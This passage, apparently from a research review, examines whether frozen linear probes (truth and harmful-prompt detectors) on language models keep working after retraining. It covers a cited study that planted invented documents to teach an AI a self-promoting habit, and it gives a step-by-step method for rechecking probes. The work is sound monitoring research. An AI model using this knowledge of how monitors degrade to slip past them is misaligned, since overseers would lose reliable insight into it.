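These results matter for interpreting the transfer experiments. Tsatsos kept the inputs identical by giving every model the bare prompt, so the instruction-tuned models ran without their usual chat format. In some of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the chat format or built-in instructions changed along with the weights. This is closer to what happens in practice, but we can't separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the changed input.

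### How close the evidence comes to continued pretraining

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, broadly defined to include distillation, instruction tuning, low-rank adapters and reinforcement learning. The prompt experiments did not change the model's weights. None of these studies followed a frozen probe through long continued pretraining on a new language or subject.

The closest evidence comes from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They trained models by next-token prediction on about 40,000 invented documents (13 to 14 million tokens) describing an AI system with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. In some runs they trained a chat model on the documents directly. In others they trained its base model and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. This second method, which they call grafting, was meant to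 approximate a model that had seen the documents before its chat training.

Before this training, they fitted probes on the chat model to tell true statements from false ones about cities, translations, numbers and general facts. The table shows the frozen probes' AUC on such statements, averaged over four habits.

| Model | Format | Unmodified | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
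| Qwen3 14B | Plain statement | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 14B | Chat, no system prompt | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 14B | Chat, system prompt for the invented AI | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain statement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chat, no system prompt | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chat, system prompt for the invented AI | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The probes still worked well, particularly in the grafted models. The perfect scores in the first column match the probes' accuracy on the statements they were trained on, so the table probably overstates how well the probes would work on new statements. Even on the unmodified Qwen model, AUC averaged only 0.947 when the probes were tested on a subject left out of their training.

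The losses also depended on how the training presented the documents. When Nutter and colleagues put a special tag before each document, the directly trained Qwen model's score in chat format without a system prompt was 0.97 instead of 0.90. The tag also weakened the habit that the documents were meant to teach.

The same probes did worse at telling real people, companies and objects from fictional or made-up ones. On Qwen, AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.75 after grafting and to 0.65 after direct training. On Llama, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.83 and 0.82 respectively. But the directly trained Qwen model had also started to treat fictional things as real. It gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 3% before training. A truth probe that scores fictional companies as real in such a model may be reading the model's changed beliefs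 correctly. Without refitted probes for comparison, it is hard to tell whether this is happening or the old probe no longer lines up with the model's representations.

This training used the same next-token objective as continued pretraining, but on far less text than developers usually use, all on one narrow theme. The low-rank adapters also limited how the weights could change. Shire and Kim also made one comparison without chat training, between the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. AUC stayed at 0.916, but the probe flagged about three times as many harmless prompts. It is unclear whether this is a case of continued pretraining, since a new version of a model need not be a continuation of the old one.

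These results may not hold for longer training. If the learning-rate laws from the grammar experiments apply to large models, a probe that still works after a short run could fail as training continues.

### How to check an old probe

The checks below go from the smallest change to the largest. A new threshold requires estimating one number. A linear map requires estimating many more, but needs no labels. Refitting the probe needs labelled examples that cover everything it should detect, and the refitted probe may rely on a different cue from the old one.

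Scoring the frozen probe on the new model requires labelled examples that were not used to train the probe or choose its threshold. Both the old and new models should process the same examples, each in the format it will use in practice. If those formats differ, both models should also process the examples in a single shared format.

The labels must also still be correct for the retrained model. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model, but a label for what the old model believed or would have answered may be wrong after retraining.

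Recording both the AUC and the error rates at the old threshold is important. Measuring low error rates precisely takes many examples. If a probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, a sample of 1,000 harmless prompts will produce about 10 false alarms, but the count can easily vary by chance from 4 to 16, or 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 prompts, the range is about 80 to 120, or 0.8% to 1.2%.

If retraining has changed the probe's error rates without lowering its AUC, a new threshold can restore the intended rate of false alarms. Choosing one only requires scoring a set of known harmless prompts again with the retrained model. These prompts should resemble those the probe will see in use, since a threshold chosen on one dataset can fail badly on another, as happened between XSTest and OR-Bench. Measuring how many harmful prompts the probe now catches requires labelled harmful examples.

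If AUC has fallen, the next step is to fit a linear map from the new model's activations to the old model's, using unlabelled text, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. The threshold then needs checking again. In Shire and Kim's tests, a map fitted by a form of least squares preserved AUC, but the share of harmless prompts flagged missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations, it missed by that much in 13. The shrinkage that least squares causes may explain much of the difference.

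If the map doesn't help enough, the last step is to refit the probe on labelled examples and test it on separate ones.

| Result on the new model | What it implies |
|---|---|
| AUC and error rates both hold | The old probe still works on this kind of input, though a refitted one may do better |
| AUC holds, but error rates change | The order of the scores has survived, and a new threshold may be enough |
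| AUC falls, but a linear map restores it | The information is still linearly available, and the old probe was misaligned |
| The map fails, but refitting works | The information is linearly available, but the map missed it, perhaps because the text used to fit it was unsuitable |
| Refitting fails too | With enough good labels, this suggests that the property is no longer linearly readable at this layer, though another layer or a nonlinear probe may still find it |

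Someone who only wants a working probe may not need to know whether the information survived or the model relearned it from the new training. The distinction matters if the probe is supposed to track the same internal concept over time. In that case, the new probe should also be tested on examples that have the intended property without obvious cues, such as alarming words, and on examples that have the cues without the property.

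A probe's test result applies only to the version of the model tested, because further training may make a failing probe work or a working one fail. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments, the frozen probes' AUC for telling real from fictional things on the directly trained Qwen model fell to 0.65 after training on the invented documents. After further training on conversations, the same probes reached 0.91, higher than on the original model.
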